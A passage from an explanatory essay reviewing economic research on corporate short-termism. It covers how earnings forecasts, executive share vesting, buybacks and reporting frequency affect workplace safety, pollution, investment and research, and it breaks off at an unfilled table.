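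Private-equity buyouts offer another way to compare the explanations. They usually add a lot of debt, so injuries should rise if a shortage of cash causes them. Buyouts also take listed companies off the stock market, which ends the pressure to meet analysts' forecasts. Bradley and colleagues describe a study by Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Wardlaw which found that injury rates fell significantly after buyouts of listed companies. This favors the earnings-pressure explanation, although private-equity owners may also improve safety because they plan to sell the company and expect buyers to examine its safety record.

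### The Texas City explosion

The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured at least 170. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on cost-cutting. According to Cohn and Wardlaw's summary of the board's findings, the refinery repeatedly decided not to replace a worn valve because of pressure to reduce costs. They cite the explosion as an extreme example of a workplace cutting safety spending to stay within a short-term budget.

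To link the explosion to a quarterly earnings forecast, an investigator would need evidence that BP executives cut the refinery's budget to meet one. BP was earning billions of dollars a quarter, and the price of one valve could not have changed its earnings per share by a cent. Executives might still have set tight budgets for every plant to satisfy investors, but they might equally have thought the refinery was wasteful or wanted the money for other projects.

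The case shows that skipped maintenance can contribute to a disaster that costs far more than the maintenance saved. It doesn't show how often this happens, because investigators write long reports about refineries that explode, not about those that put off the same repair without harm. Counts of ordinary injuries would not necessarily have given a warning. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the most common workplace injury in the United States in 2012 was a sprain, strain or tear. A plant can have few of these injuries while a dangerous fault goes unrepaired.

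### More analysts, fewer injuries

Bradley and colleagues found fewer workplace injuries at companies with more analysts, the opposite of what one might expect if analysts' forecasts push managers to neglect safety. They used 31,336 yearly workplace records from 1,856 companies between 2002 and 2011. A company at the 75th percentile of analyst coverage had 1.27 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers than a company at the 25th percentile, a difference equal to 16.4 percent of the average injury rate. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for whether companies had just met their forecasts.

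Bradley and colleagues interpret this as evidence that analysts monitor companies. Accidents can cost shareholders money, so analysts have a reason to monitor safety even if they don't care about workers. Companies with more analysts more often tied executives' pay to safety, and their executives and analysts were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. The link between analyst coverage and safety was also stronger when the analysts worked nearby, perhaps because they could visit more easily.

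Large companies attract more analysts and may be safer anyway, so the researchers also studied companies that lost analysts when brokerage firms closed or merged. Injury rates at their workplaces were afterward 33.2 percent higher than at similar workplaces whose owners had not lost analysts. An effect that large is hard to believe, because a company typically loses only one analyst in a brokerage closure or merger, yet the estimate is twice the difference in injury rates between companies at the 25th and 75th percentiles of analyst coverage.

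The finding is also hard to reconcile with the earlier study by Irani and Oesch, who found that companies did less real earnings management after losing an analyst. If companies often cut safety to meet forecasts, injuries should then have fallen. The evidence doesn't settle why the results differ, but perhaps companies that lost an analyst became less eager to cut research and other spending that analysts follow, and also less careful about safety because fewer people asked about it.

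Still, the results of Bradley and colleagues are compatible with those of Caskey and Ozel. A company needs only one or two analysts to have a forecast it can miss. A tenth analyst may add little pressure to meet it, but is another outsider who might notice a dangerous plant.

### Pollution when companies just meet forecasts

Companies can also cut spending on pollution control without investors noticing. A factory can run its filters less often or delay servicing them, and most of the savings are in operating costs, which would otherwise soon reduce profit. In *Gone with the wind*, Liu, Shen and colleagues looked for evidence of this in sulfur dioxide emissions from individual Chinese workplaces between 2003 and 2012. Sulfur dioxide causes acid rain and damages the lungs.

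According to a summary by the Smith School of Business, where two of the researchers work, companies under pressure to meet earnings expectations released 0.257 kilograms more sulfur dioxide per 1,000 yuan of output than other companies, or 26.7 percent more. Higher production alone would not explain the gap, because emissions were measured relative to output.

The gap was smaller under closer government monitoring, such as in zones with special sulfur dioxide controls and during the 2008 Beijing Olympics. It was larger at state-owned companies, particularly those tied to the central government, which faced weaker enforcement. Privately owned companies showed no such increase, so the headline figure is a poor guide to what a typical private company would do.

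The closest US evidence comes from *Meet, beat, and pollute*, a 2022 study by Thomas, Yao, Zhang and Zhu. US companies released about 15 percent more toxic chemicals when they met or just beat earnings forecasts than when they missed them or beat them by more, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The data come from the Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories report their own yearly releases of hundreds of chemicals to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The researchers compared each of 559 companies with itself in other years between 1994 and 2018, so a company that always pollutes heavily would not distort the result.

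Several details suggest that these companies spent less on pollution control. In the years when they just met their forecasts, production did not rise unusually, but the cost of making their goods fell relative to sales. The same companies showed no sign of cutting research or advertising. Their emissions of sulfur dioxide, lead and ozone, which US agencies monitor much more closely than most chemicals in the inventory, did not rise. As in China, pollution rose where it was least likely to bring a quick penalty. But the researchers had no direct records of spending on pollution control.

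Companies with good environmental ratings increased their pollution more than other companies did, although the researchers had expected them to resist the temptation. The highly rated companies released less pollution on average, so they may have been able to release more for a year before regulators or customers objected.

Pollution mostly harms people who live nearby, not the company's owners. A company that saves money on filters and never pays a fine may enrich its owners at its neighbors' expense, which is harmful but not short-termist. But if this were the only motive, the company would have reason to save the money every year. Its pollution rises in the years when it just meets the forecast, which suggests that managers normally consider cleaner operation worth its cost and make an exception when they need the earnings.

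## Natural experiments: vesting dates, buybacks and reporting frequency

In Terry's comparison of research budgets and the studies of injuries and pollution, companies that just meet their forecasts may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. A natural experiment can reduce this problem by using an event, such as a date fixed years earlier or a new rule, that puts some managers under more pressure than others for reasons unrelated to their companies' prospects. If the managers under more pressure then cut investment and managers of similar companies don't, the pressure is the most likely cause.

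Shore's brokerage mergers were one such event. Economists have found others in executives' pay, the arithmetic of earnings per share and the rules on how often companies report.

Even a perfect natural experiment would not show whether a cut was a mistake or, as Jensen would expect, removed waste. Researchers also need to know what the companies cut and how they fared afterwards.

### Shares that vest on a date fixed years earlier

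Companies pay executives partly in shares and stock options that the executives can't sell or use until they "vest" on a later date. Most grants take three to five years to vest in full, so the amount that vests in a given quarter depends mainly on decisions the board made years before. When a large grant vests, the chief executive can sell more stock, which corresponds to a rise in π, the fraction of stock that the manager in Stein's model sells at the current price.

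Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, used vesting dates to test whether chief executives cut investment when they are about to sell stock. Using 26,724 quarterly records from US companies between 2006 and 2010, they compared quarters when a lot of stock vested with other quarters at the same company. The average amount that vested was $785,000, but nothing vested in 62 percent of the quarters.

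When the amount of equity vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, the chief executive sold about $140,000 more stock that quarter, an increase of 16 percent over the average. Growth in research and capital spending was lower by an annualized 0.2 percent of the company's assets, which is 11 percent of average investment, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. A bigger cut would have been surprising, because for every dollar of equity that vested in an average quarter, the chief executive held about seven more that would not vest until a later year and would lose value if the company suffered.

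The researchers used vesting dates instead of actual sales because a chief executive who privately expects bad news may both sell stock and cut investment. The expected bad news would then explain the cuts, rather than a wish for a high share price.

Chief executives also seem to have benefited from the cuts. In quarters when more stock vested, companies were more likely to publish optimistic earnings forecasts, and analysts raised their own. Chief executives sold the most stock just after the optimistic forecasts. Their companies also became more likely to beat analysts' consensus forecast narrowly, but no more likely to beat it by a wide margin.

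Edmans and colleagues consider two other explanations. Boards might schedule grants to vest when they expect good investment opportunities to run out. They would have to predict a particular quarter several years ahead, and the result held when the researchers counted only grants at least two years old. It is harder to exclude the possibility that chief executives were cutting waste. A general drive for efficiency should have reduced other costs too, and the researchers found no such change. But a chief executive could cancel a few poor projects without changing anything else, so this test is suggestive at best.

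### An accounting rule that released options early

Until the mid-2000s, US companies could leave most of the cost of stock options out of reported profit. FAS 123-R, an accounting standard adopted in December 2004, ended this. It also covered unvested options granted years earlier, but a company could avoid the charge on these by letting them vest before the standard took effect. In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, Ladika and Sautner study 723 companies that did so. At these companies, the chief executive's incentives from unvested stock and options fell by 78 percent.

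The deadline depended on the company's fiscal year, because the standard applied from the first fiscal year that began after June 15, 2005. A company whose fiscal year ended on June 30 had to release its options by June 30, 2005, while one whose year ended on May 31 had eleven months longer, until May 31, 2006. Most companies had chosen their fiscal years long before anyone proposed the standard, so which deadline a company faced was close to random. The researchers tested whether companies with early deadlines also cut investment earlier.

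Total investment, including research, fell by $14 million at the median company that let its options vest early. The cuts were larger where the chief executive's incentives had shortened more. These companies soon reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a time. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65 percent more options and sold most of the shares they received.

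The size of the cut is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, Ladika and Sautner (2014) estimated that a typical increase in the share of options released reduced the median company's capital spending by $3 million relative to its industry. That figure excludes research spending, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. Research spending also fell in the draft, but not by enough to rule out chance.

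The early release of options may also have affected investment by encouraging executives to leave. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2015) found that early release let chief executives keep an extra $1.5 million if they left, and that voluntary departures rose from 6 to 19 percent. Some of the investment cuts may therefore have come from executives who were about to leave, or from successors with different plans. A departing executive also has a short horizon, but that is a different problem from wanting a high share price before selling shares.

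The accounting charge itself may also have reduced investment. Companies that let options vest early avoided charges averaging 23 percent of their net income. A company with an early deadline that kept some options unvested had to record their cost sooner, and it might have cut investment to protect its reported profit. If so, the estimate overstates the effect of executives' freedom to sell, because the fiscal calendar also affected investment through earnings pressure on the whole company.

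Both pay studies nevertheless find that investment falls when chief executives become free to sell their equity, although one study relies on thousands of scattered vesting dates and the other on a single rule. Together they support Stein's prediction about π better than any comparison of company accounts could.

### Buying back shares to reach the forecast

A company can buy back its own shares to raise its earnings per share without earning more. *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2015) gives the example of a company with 1 billion shares that is heading for earnings of $2.99 a share when analysts expect $3.00. It spends $600 million to buy back 10 million shares at $60 each. The company loses about $5 million of after-tax interest on the cash, so its profit falls from $2.99 billion to about $2.985 billion. Divided among the remaining 990 million shares,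 this comes to $3.01 each, a cent above the forecast.

Such a buyback is expensive. The company in the example spends 1 percent of its market value to gain two cents, and it may have to cut investment to pay for part of it.

To test this, the researchers used US data from 1988 to 2010 to estimate what each company would have earned per share without any buyback. They compared companies that would have narrowly missed the forecast with companies that would have met it anyway. The two groups had similar investment and employment beforehand, so which side of the forecast a company fell on was probably close to chance. But the probability of a buyback large enough to add a cent to earnings per share was about 3.5 percent for companies just below the forecast and under 1.5 percent for those just above it.

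Over the next four quarters, the companies that would have missed the forecast without a buyback reduced capital spending by about 10 percent of the average, employment by 5 percent and research by 3 percent, compared with companies that would have met it. The effects came mainly from companies that mention earnings per share in the proxy statements they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Companies with little access to finance, which could not easily afford a large buyback, showed no significant effect. Almeida and colleagues take these results as evidence that the buybacks caused the cuts.

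But the amounts don't fit this explanation well. Companies just below the line spent an extra 0.13 to 0.37 percent of their assets on buybacks in a single quarter. Their capital spending was then lower by 0.10 to 0.22 percent of assets in each of the next four quarters, or 0.40 to 0.88 percent in total. Even the smallest total is more than the largest estimate of the extra buybacks, and it leaves out the savings on research and wages. The companies also ran down their cash. Either the estimated cuts are too large, or managers who feared a miss cut investment for other reasons besides paying for buybacks. The finding is therefore better evidence about earnings pressure than about buybacks.

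It is also weak evidence about buybacks made for other reasons. Marginal Revolution's *Share repurchases do not discourage investment* (2025) quotes a study that compared companies that bought back shares with listed and private companies that didn't, allowing for differences in growth opportunities. The study found no sign that buybacks reduce investment. This doesn't contradict the result for companies close to the earnings forecast, because many companies buy back shares to return cash they have no good use for.

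On average, shareholders did not lose from the forecast-driven buybacks. Companies that used a buyback to turn a narrow miss into a narrow beat got the same favorable share-price reaction as those that beat the forecast without one, and their later profitability was similar. The reaction was 0.23 percentage points weaker when the company also cut investment or jobs in the same quarter. This suggests that some of the cuts were harmful, but companies that cut investment to pay for a buyback may have been weaker to begin with.

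### Less research but better patents

If the cuts fell on good research, one would expect the companies' inventions to suffer. Almeida, Fos and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation Under Pressure*, found the opposite. They applied the same comparison to 2,312 companies that had recently filed patents, with data from 1988 to 2015. In the year after a company would have narrowly missed its forecast without a buyback:

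- research spending fell by 0.03 percent of assets, which is less than 1 percent of a typical research budget
- later inventors cited the company's new patents about eight more times, on a base of 566 citations a year
- the estimated value of the new patents rose by $7 million, on a base of about $550 million
- the number of patents rose slightly

The value estimate comes from how the share price moved when the company received each patent. The changes are all small, but the amount of research and the quality of the results moved in opposite directions.

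The gains came entirely from companies that had previously produced many patents per dollar of research, and these companies didn't cut their research budgets on average. Companies that had produced few patents per dollar did cut their budgets, with no measurable decline in their patents. Under pressure, companies also filed more patents in fields new to them. The gains lasted about three years.

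The researchers interpret this much as Jensen would have. In their view, having to find cash for a buyback makes managers reconsider which projects deserve money and drop the weak ones. The finding is the most direct evidence that short-term pressure can be useful, because the study measured what the research produced as well as what it cost.

The result seems to conflict with Terry's finding that patents grew more slowly at just-meeting firms, but the two comparisons sort companies differently. Terry counts a company that reached its forecast by cutting research as a just-meeting firm. The buyback comparison puts the same company in the group that needed no buyback, because research cuts raise earnings before any shares are bought. If enough companies in that group had already cut research, they would later have weaker patent results, and the companies under pressure to buy back shares would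 look better than they were. Almeida and colleagues found no jump in research cuts or accounting adjustments at the line between the two groups, which makes this explanation less likely.

The pressure in this study also lasted only one quarter. Managers may respond to a single quarter of pressure by dropping their weakest projects, but they will eventually run out of weak projects if the pressure recurs every quarter.

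Companies seem to adjust their factories less well than their laboratories. In the 2024 paper *Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, Fos, Almeida and colleagues used plant-level census data and found that companies under this kind of pressure made cuts at plants whether or not they were productive. They link the pattern to difficulties in the labor market, such as bargaining with unions, and suggest that companies can move researchers between projects more easily than they can reorganize plants.

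### From yearly to quarterly reports in the United States

Buybacks and vesting dates change the pressure on a manager for a quarter or two, whereas a change in how often companies must report their results could alter it permanently. Researchers cannot compare reporting frequencies among listed US companies today because all of them report quarterly, but in the middle of the twentieth century some reported less often.

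The SEC required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. Stock exchanges had their own rules. The New York Stock Exchange had pressed its companies to report quarterly since the 1920s, and by the mid-1950s about 90 percent of them did. The American Stock Exchange resisted quarterly reporting until 1962. Companies therefore had to switch to more frequent reporting at different times, while others of similar size in the same industry already reported that often.

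Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, identified 545 cases in which a rule or an exchange forced a company to report more often. They matched each company with one that already reported quarterly and followed both for up to five years before and after the change. If investment fell from 10 to 8 percent of assets at the first company and from 10 to 9.5 percent at its match, they would attribute 1.5 points of the first company's decline to more frequent reporting and the other 0.5 points to whatever affected both companies.

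Investment in plant and equipment fell by 1.5 to 1.9 percent of assets at the companies that had to report more often, and it stayed lower for at least five years. These companies normally invested about 9 percent of assets a year, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Their investment therefore fell by between a sixth and a fifth, far more than in the studies of vesting.

This is surprising, because cutting spending on equipment barely helps a quarter's profit, and Stein expected such spending to suffer least. Kraft and colleagues propose a different mechanism. A company that builds a plant to enter a new market may wait a year or more for customers. If it reports annually, the first profit figure investors see may already include some of the new sales. If it reports quarterly, they see several poor results first and may conclude that the plant was a mistake. A manager who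 worries about the share price may therefore not build it. No earnings target is involved, so this kind of short-termism would not make companies' earnings bunch just above forecasts.

Other results in the study support this explanation over the idea that frequent reports stopped managers from wasting money. Productivity and sales growth fell, whereas companies that cut only wasteful projects should have produced as much as before with fewer resources. The investment cuts were also mainly in industries where new plant takes longer to raise profit, and the companies did not reduce inventories or other assets that pay off quickly.

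The main weakness is the study's age. The researchers could not find usable figures on research spending for the period, and investors then had few sources of news about a company besides its reports. Kraft and colleagues argue that the effect could be larger today, because managers and investors have become more concerned with current share prices. It could also be smaller, because investors now learn so much between reports that they would learn less from an additional one. The companies that had to change were also not chosen at random, and many were on an exchange that had resisted quarterly reporting. Their investment had previously moved in parallel with that of the matched companies, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that it would have continued to do so without the change.

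### Why the European results differ

In 2004 the European Union adopted a directive that required listed companies to publish an "interim management statement" in the first and third quarters, in addition to their half-yearly reports. The EU dropped the requirement in 2013. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal studied the effects in the United Kingdom, using a method similar to that of the US study, and found no fall in investment in plant and equipment.

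The simplest explanation is that the two rules required different things. American companies had to publish quarterly accounts. European companies only had to describe their position and performance in words, and 94 percent of the UK companies that the rule forced to issue statements gave no quarterly figures for sales and earnings, so investors had no new profit figure from which to judge a project too early. Kraft and colleagues have an interest in this argument because it defends their own result, but it is convincing. It would be more convincing if the two cases were not also half a century apart, since UK companies in 2007 had different shareholders and more analysts to deal with than American companies in 1955.

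The European statements did have some effect, however. Kraft and colleagues cite a study by Jürgen Ernstberger and others that found more real earnings management after the directive. In *How Does Earnings Pressure Inhibit Corporate Innovation?*, Marchesini looked at how companies did research, not how much they spent on it. The stock markets that had required only half-yearly reports adopted the new rule at different times between January 2007 and April 2009. Marchesini compared manufacturers in these markets with those in markets that already required quarterly reports, using a sample of 373 companies with European patents.

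After the change, fewer of the companies' patent applications cited scientific journals, a sign that the companies were relying less on basic science. The applications also covered a narrower range of technologies. In later years, other inventors cited the companies' patents less, and fewer of the patents were breakthroughs, which Marchesini defines as the most-cited 5 percent in a technical field and year. The comparison controls for research spending, so smaller budgets would not explain the decline.

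| | United States, 1955 to 1970 | Europe, from 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies had to publish | Accounts, at first half-yearly and then quarterly | Short narrative statements for two quarters a year |
| Investment in plant and equipment | Fell by 1.5 to 1.9 percent of assets | No fall found in the UK |
| Other changes | Lower productivity and slower sales growth | More real earnings management, less use of basic science, fewer breakthroughs |

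These European findings can all be true, because a company can keep its total investment steady while moving money from slow, uncertain projects to quick, predictable ones. But if most of the statements contained no profit figures, it is odd that they changed companies' research so much. The new rule also arrived around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't affect every country equally. And the companies that had to change had relied on science more than the others before the rule, then fell to about the same level, so some of that fall might have happened anyway.

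Marchesini's later work with Raffaele Conti and Giovanni Valentini suggests that more frequent reporting can help or harm a company depending on how mature its research operation is, according to IESE Insight, a business school publication. In a broader study of listed US companies, those under greater short-term financial pressure tended to produce fewer influential and novel inventions, according to INFORMS's *Are Quarterly Earnings Pressures Hurting Companies’ Long-Term Innovation Prospects?* (2026). The 2024 buyback paper found more citations under pressure, so the effect on the quality of innovation remains unsettled. Sudden, brief pressure may well have different effects from pressure that a manager expects to last.

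Frequent reporting can also make investors more short-sighted. In *More Frequent Reports Hurt Firms, Shareholders*, an interview from the Fuqua School of Business, Vashishtha describes a study with Vikas Agarwal and Venkatachalam in which fund managers became more myopic when their funds had to disclose holdings more often. A fund manager whose clients check the portfolio every quarter has less reason to hold shares in a company whose projects will take years, so disclosure rules for funds could add to the pressure on the companies they invest in.

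### Listed and private companies

Private companies don't publish quarterly results for stock-market investors, so comparing them with listed companies might show the total effect of market pressure. According to Kraft and colleagues, John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found that private companies invested more than listed ones, by 3.7 to 6.8 percent of assets. That difference is two to four times the effect Kraft and colleagues found for reporting frequency. Ladika and Sautner cite another comparison in which private companies also did more exploratory research, while listed ones concentrated on improving what they already had.

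Such large gaps probably reflect more than short-termism. Founders may list a company when its fastest growth is over, or keep it private because they have ambitious plans and don't want to explain them. Listing also changes who owns the company and what it can borrow. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, finance chiefs at private companies were just as willing to cut spending as those at public companies.

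### The 2026 proposal on half-yearly reports

The SEC reopened the question of reporting frequency on May 5, 2026, when it proposed letting companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly. Companies that chose this would file a new Form 10-S instead of Form 10-Q. The SEC received so many comments that it was still posting them that summer. The proposal was still pending in late November.

Supporters of less frequent reporting can point to the American evidence from 1955 to 1970, the only large test of mandatory quarterly accounts. They can also cite executives who have tried it, such as Paul Polman, who ended quarterly reports at Unilever in 2009 as its chief executive. Polman said that managers there no longer discussed delaying a product launch by a month or two to suit the quarter. He was judging his own decision, but his example is at least specific. Laboratory evidence gives weaker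 support. *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* describes an experiment in which frequent reports made participants only modestly more short-sighted.

Opponents of less frequent reporting can cite the UK result, although it is weak evidence about rules that require full quarterly accounts. They can also cite research finding that investors accept a lower return from companies they know more about. Kraft and colleagues note that the same American rule changes reduced companies' cost of capital, so reporting less often could make investment more expensive. But in the historical data, investment fell even though capital became cheaper, which suggests that short-termism had the stronger effect at the time.

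A different objection is that reporting frequency is the wrong target. CFA Institute's *Corporate Myopia* (2025), a blog post from the investment professionals' association, argues that most US companies plan their investments over years, and that the timing of executives' pay puts far more pressure on their decisions than the timing of reports does. The pay studies lend this some support, because investment fell when chief executives became free to sell shares, with no change in reporting frequency. But every company in those studies reported quarterly throughout, so they can't show that reporting frequency doesn't matter. Quarterly reports may be part of why a chief executive who is about to sell can profit from cutting investment.

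The rule would also change little if companies kept publishing earnings releases every quarter, because they would have the same forecasts to meet. Kraft and colleagues describe models in which this is the likely outcome. In these models, managers would be better off if they could all commit to disclosing less, but each has a reason to keep disclosing because investors want the information.

If the SEC adopts the rule as proposed, it may not produce another good natural experiment, because companies would choose whether to report less often. Those with long projects and patient shareholders would probably switch first. They might then invest more than other companies, but they might have done so under quarterly reporting too.

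## What the cuts cost firms and the economy

The natural experiments suggest that short-term pressure makes managers cut investment, but a company's owners lose only if the cancelled work was worth more than it would have cost. Such a cut is harmful whether or not investors recognize it, but their recognition affects how long executives can profit from it. The wider economy can lose even when the owners gain, because research often benefits people who did not pay for it.

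### What later share prices reveal

Most evidence on whether these cuts hurt owners comes from share prices, but normal returns after a cut don't prove that it was harmless. Suppose a company cancels a good project to meet a forecast, and this reduces the long-run value of a $100 share by $3. If investors realize this at once, the price falls to $97 and then earns normal returns. If they see only the good earnings, the price might rise to $102 and then sink to $97 over the next few years. The owners lose $3 either way, but a researcher who follows the shares after the announcement will find poor returns only if investors were slow to notice.

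In *Making Sense of Cents*, Bhojraj, Hribar and colleagues (2009) found signs that investors are slow to notice these costs. They studied companies that just beat analysts' forecasts with low-quality earnings, meaning they had cut discretionary spending or managed accruals. Shares in these companies at first did better than shares in companies that missed the forecast with high-quality earnings, but did worse over three years. Companies that cut spending to beat the forecast also issued more stock in the following year, and their insiders sold more. Bhojraj and colleagues conclude that the managers understood what they were doing. However, a company that needs such measures to reach its forecast may have a weaker business, so some of the later decline might have happened anyway.

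Tong and Zhang found that the penalty for cutting research to reach an earnings goal was larger where investors were sophisticated. Institutional Investor's *New Evidence Shows That Investors See Through Short-Termism* describes an earlier version of the study, which covered about 2,700 US companies from 1972 to 2008. That version compared companies that reached their targets only by cutting research with companies that could have avoided reporting a loss by cutting research but did not. The companies that cut research had lower returns.

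Managers may cut research to meet a forecast even if the cut lowers the share price. If missing the forecast would lower the price by $5 and an obvious research cut would lower it by $3, a manager who cares about the price will make the cut.

The penalty was smaller at companies that had been investing too much, which suggests that investors consider some research cuts useful. Chan, Lin and Wang (2015) also support this view, finding that large research cuts came just after operating performance had deteriorated and were followed by unusually high share returns. Perhaps managers were ending projects that no longer made sense, and investors were slow to recognize the benefit. But large cuts at struggling companies are quite different from small ones that add a cent to earnings, so this finding is weak evidence about cuts made to meet earnings targets.

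### Buybacks and acquisitions before executives sell

Research cuts rarely have a clear date, because companies report research spending quarterly along with everything else, and many other decisions also affect a company's share price over several years. Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022) therefore studied share buybacks and acquisitions instead in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*. As in the earlier vesting study, the source of pressure was the amount of a chief executive's stock and options vesting at a particular time.

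In months when the amount of vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, companies were 1.2 percentage points more likely to buy back shares (the average probability was 24.5 percent) and 0.2 points more likely to announce an acquisition (the average was 5.7 percent). The same increase was associated with returns about 1.1 percentage points lower over the three years after a buyback and 0.5 points lower over the two years after an acquisition.

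Chief executives tended to sell their own shares soon after the company bought some back, which is hard to reconcile with the usual justification for buybacks, that the shares are cheap. Edmans and colleagues also describe the software company Bazaarvoice, which bought its main competitor in June 2012. Its share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. The US Department of Justice then brought an antitrust lawsuit that forced Bazaarvoice to give up the competitor, and the share price fell below $7.

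Owners' losses from such buybacks depend on why the shares later do badly. If the shares were just overpriced, a company that spends $10 million on them overpays by about $110,000, which goes from the remaining shareholders to those who sold. If the buyback caused the whole shortfall, for example by using up money for good projects, the owners of a $1 billion company lose about $11 million. The study cannot separate these explanations. Aghamolla and colleagues, including Vivian Fang, who worked on both papers, call the estimated losses economically modest.

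### Research cuts after the 2003 fund scandal

In the signaling model of Aghamolla and colleagues, managers cut research to convince investors that a fall in their company's value is temporary. This works only if cutting research costs a damaged company more than a sound one. In the model, a research budget of k returns √(2βk), where β (beta) is higher at sound companies because their research is more productive. The budget that maximizes a company's value is then β/2. Suppose this is $10 million at a sound company and $5 million at a damaged one, and each cuts $2 million. The sound company loses about $110,000 of value. The damaged one loses about $250,000, because the same cut takes a larger share of its budget and includes better projects. The sound company would be better off if it could prove its health in some other way.

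To test the model, the researchers used a mutual fund scandal that lowered share prices for reasons unrelated to the companies. In September 2003 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, accused a hedge fund of "late trading," which means buying mutual fund shares at that day's price after the market has closed. Investigators eventually implicated 25 fund families. By one estimate, these families lost an average of 14 percent of their assets within a year as investors withdrew their money. To pay those investors, the funds had to sell shares in companies that had nothing to do with the scandal.

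The researchers used 81,574 quarterly company records from 2000 to 2006. They counted the quarters in which a company met the consensus forecast or beat it by no more than a cent while spending less on research than in the previous quarter. This happened in 11.2 percent of quarters overall. It was 24.9 percentage points more likely when the implicated funds owned a relatively large part of the company.

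Investors seem to have welcomed the cuts at these exposed companies. When an exposed company met its forecast while cutting research, its shares rose by 0.9 percent more around the announcement than its earnings surprise would explain. At less exposed companies, the same combination reduced returns by 0.7 percent, which fits the penalty that Tong and Zhang found.

The researchers also followed share returns relative to the market for three years. They matched the exposed companies that cut research and met their forecasts with similar companies that missed theirs.

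| Quarters later | Exposed companies that cut research and met the forecast | Similar companies that missed | Similar exposed companies that missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | −3.7% | −4.1% |
| 4 | 3.0% | −1.9% | −2.3% |
| 8 | 4.2% | 0.5% | −1.9% |
| 12 | 6.7% | 5.4% | 1.7% |

After three years, the companies that cut research were still 5.0 points ahead of exposed companies that had missed. Their lead over the broader group had shrunk to 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

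These returns are weak evidence that the cuts helped, because every comparison company missed its forecast. The advantage may come from meeting the forecast, however a company did it. The timing also suggests this, because the companies that cut research already had their whole lead in the first row of the table. That row includes investors' reaction to the hit or miss, since companies announce their results after the quarter ends. Over the next 11 quarters, returns rose by 5.5 points at the companies that cut research, 5.8 points at the exposed companies that missed and 9.1 points at the broader group. A better test would compare exposed companies that met the forecast by cutting research with exposed companies that met it without cutting research.

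The first result, that exposed companies made more of these cuts, could also reflect earnings pressure from mutual funds. In May 2004 the SEC adopted a rule that made many mutual funds disclose their holdings quarterly instead of half-yearly, which may have put more short-term pressure on the companies they owned. When the researchers used only data from before the rule, the 24.9-point effect shrank to 10.1 points. In the full data, the effect was 43 points where the funds subject to the rule later held a lot of a company's stock, and only 6 points otherwise. The researchers conclude that short-term pressure strengthens managers' desire to signal, but most of the effect could be earnings pressure from mutual funds alone, some of which may belong to both groups.

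Other tests don't clearly separate signaling from ordinary efforts to meet a forecast. Exposed companies did not cut research when they beat the forecast by more than three cents. The model predicts this because very healthy companies don't need the signal, but a company that only wants to meet its forecast would also have no reason to cut. Investors in the model see total earnings but not the research budget, so they should react the same way to two companies with the same earnings. The extra reaction to research cuts therefore doesn't quite match the model.

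Some findings favor signaling. Insiders at the exposed companies that cut research bought more of their company's stock than insiders at exposed companies that missed, whereas Bhojraj and colleagues found more insider selling after spending cuts. Research spending also stayed below the comparison companies' level for only about two quarters, and later rose above it. The study offers some evidence that sound companies make such cuts too, but it doesn't show that the cuts made them more valuable.

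### Terry's model of targets as discipline

Terry explains why boards might not shield managers from earnings targets, as one would expect them to do if the targets reduced the value of companies. In Terry's model, managers enjoy running a large research operation because it brings prestige or makes their company bigger. Left alone, they would spend more on research than is best for the owners, an agency conflict of the kind Jensen described. The board therefore reduces a manager's pay when profit falls short of the analysts' forecast. In practice, a board could achieve much the same by leaving managers exposed to stock market pressure.

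In the simplest version of the model, the manager keeps spending on research until

1 − φ + θf = today's value of what the last dollar of research earns

Here φ (phi) is the manager's private benefit from a dollar of research, θ (theta) is the penalty for missing the forecast, and f is how much one more dollar of research raises the probability of a miss. The owners want the left-hand side to equal 1, because a dollar of research costs them a dollar. The board can achieve this by setting θ so that θf equals φ.

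In the full model, which has many different companies, managers can foresee a narrow miss and cut even good research to avoid it. Because the penalty now harms the owners, boards set it too low to cancel the whole private benefit.

Terry chose the model's parameters so that simulated companies would resemble real US ones, including in how their profits bunch at the forecast. In the resulting estimates, managers treat a dollar of research as if it cost about 91 cents without targets and about 93 cents with them.

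Terry then removed the targets from the model but left managers' taste for research in place. The average company lost 1.25 percent of its value, or about $34 million at the median company. But economic growth rose from 2 percent a year to 2.047 percent, enough to add about a quarter of a percent to output after five years. Households gained as much as they would from a permanent 1.15 percent increase in consumption. Terry notes that this gain is comparable to estimates of households' losses from inflation.

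Owners and the public have opposite interests here because companies do not capture all the benefits of their research. Other inventors build on it, and customers often pay less for a new product than it is worth to them. A manager may therefore spend more on research than is best for the owners but still less than is best for the public. In this model, targets benefit the owners on balance but lead the economy as a whole to give up later results that are more valuable.

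If this is right, boards would have no reason to end the targets. Terry suggests a government might need larger research subsidies to offset their effects. Another option is to change the accounting rule that requires firms to subtract research spending from profit immediately, though this could make company accounts less informative.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

A rough calculation accounts for most of the 0.047 percentage points of lost growth. In Terry's formula, raising the perceived cost of a dollar of research from 91 to 93 cents reduces research by about 4.5 percent. Each 1 percent cut in research means about 0.42 percent fewer new products, so a 4.5 percent cut means about 1.9 percent fewer. New products are the only source of growth in the model, so annual growth of 2 percent also falls by 1.9 percent, or about 0.04 percentage points. The rest presumably comes from details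 this calculation ignores, such as the uneven timing of the cuts.

Terry also estimated several other versions of the model.

| Version | Gain in company value from targets | Growth lost per year | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
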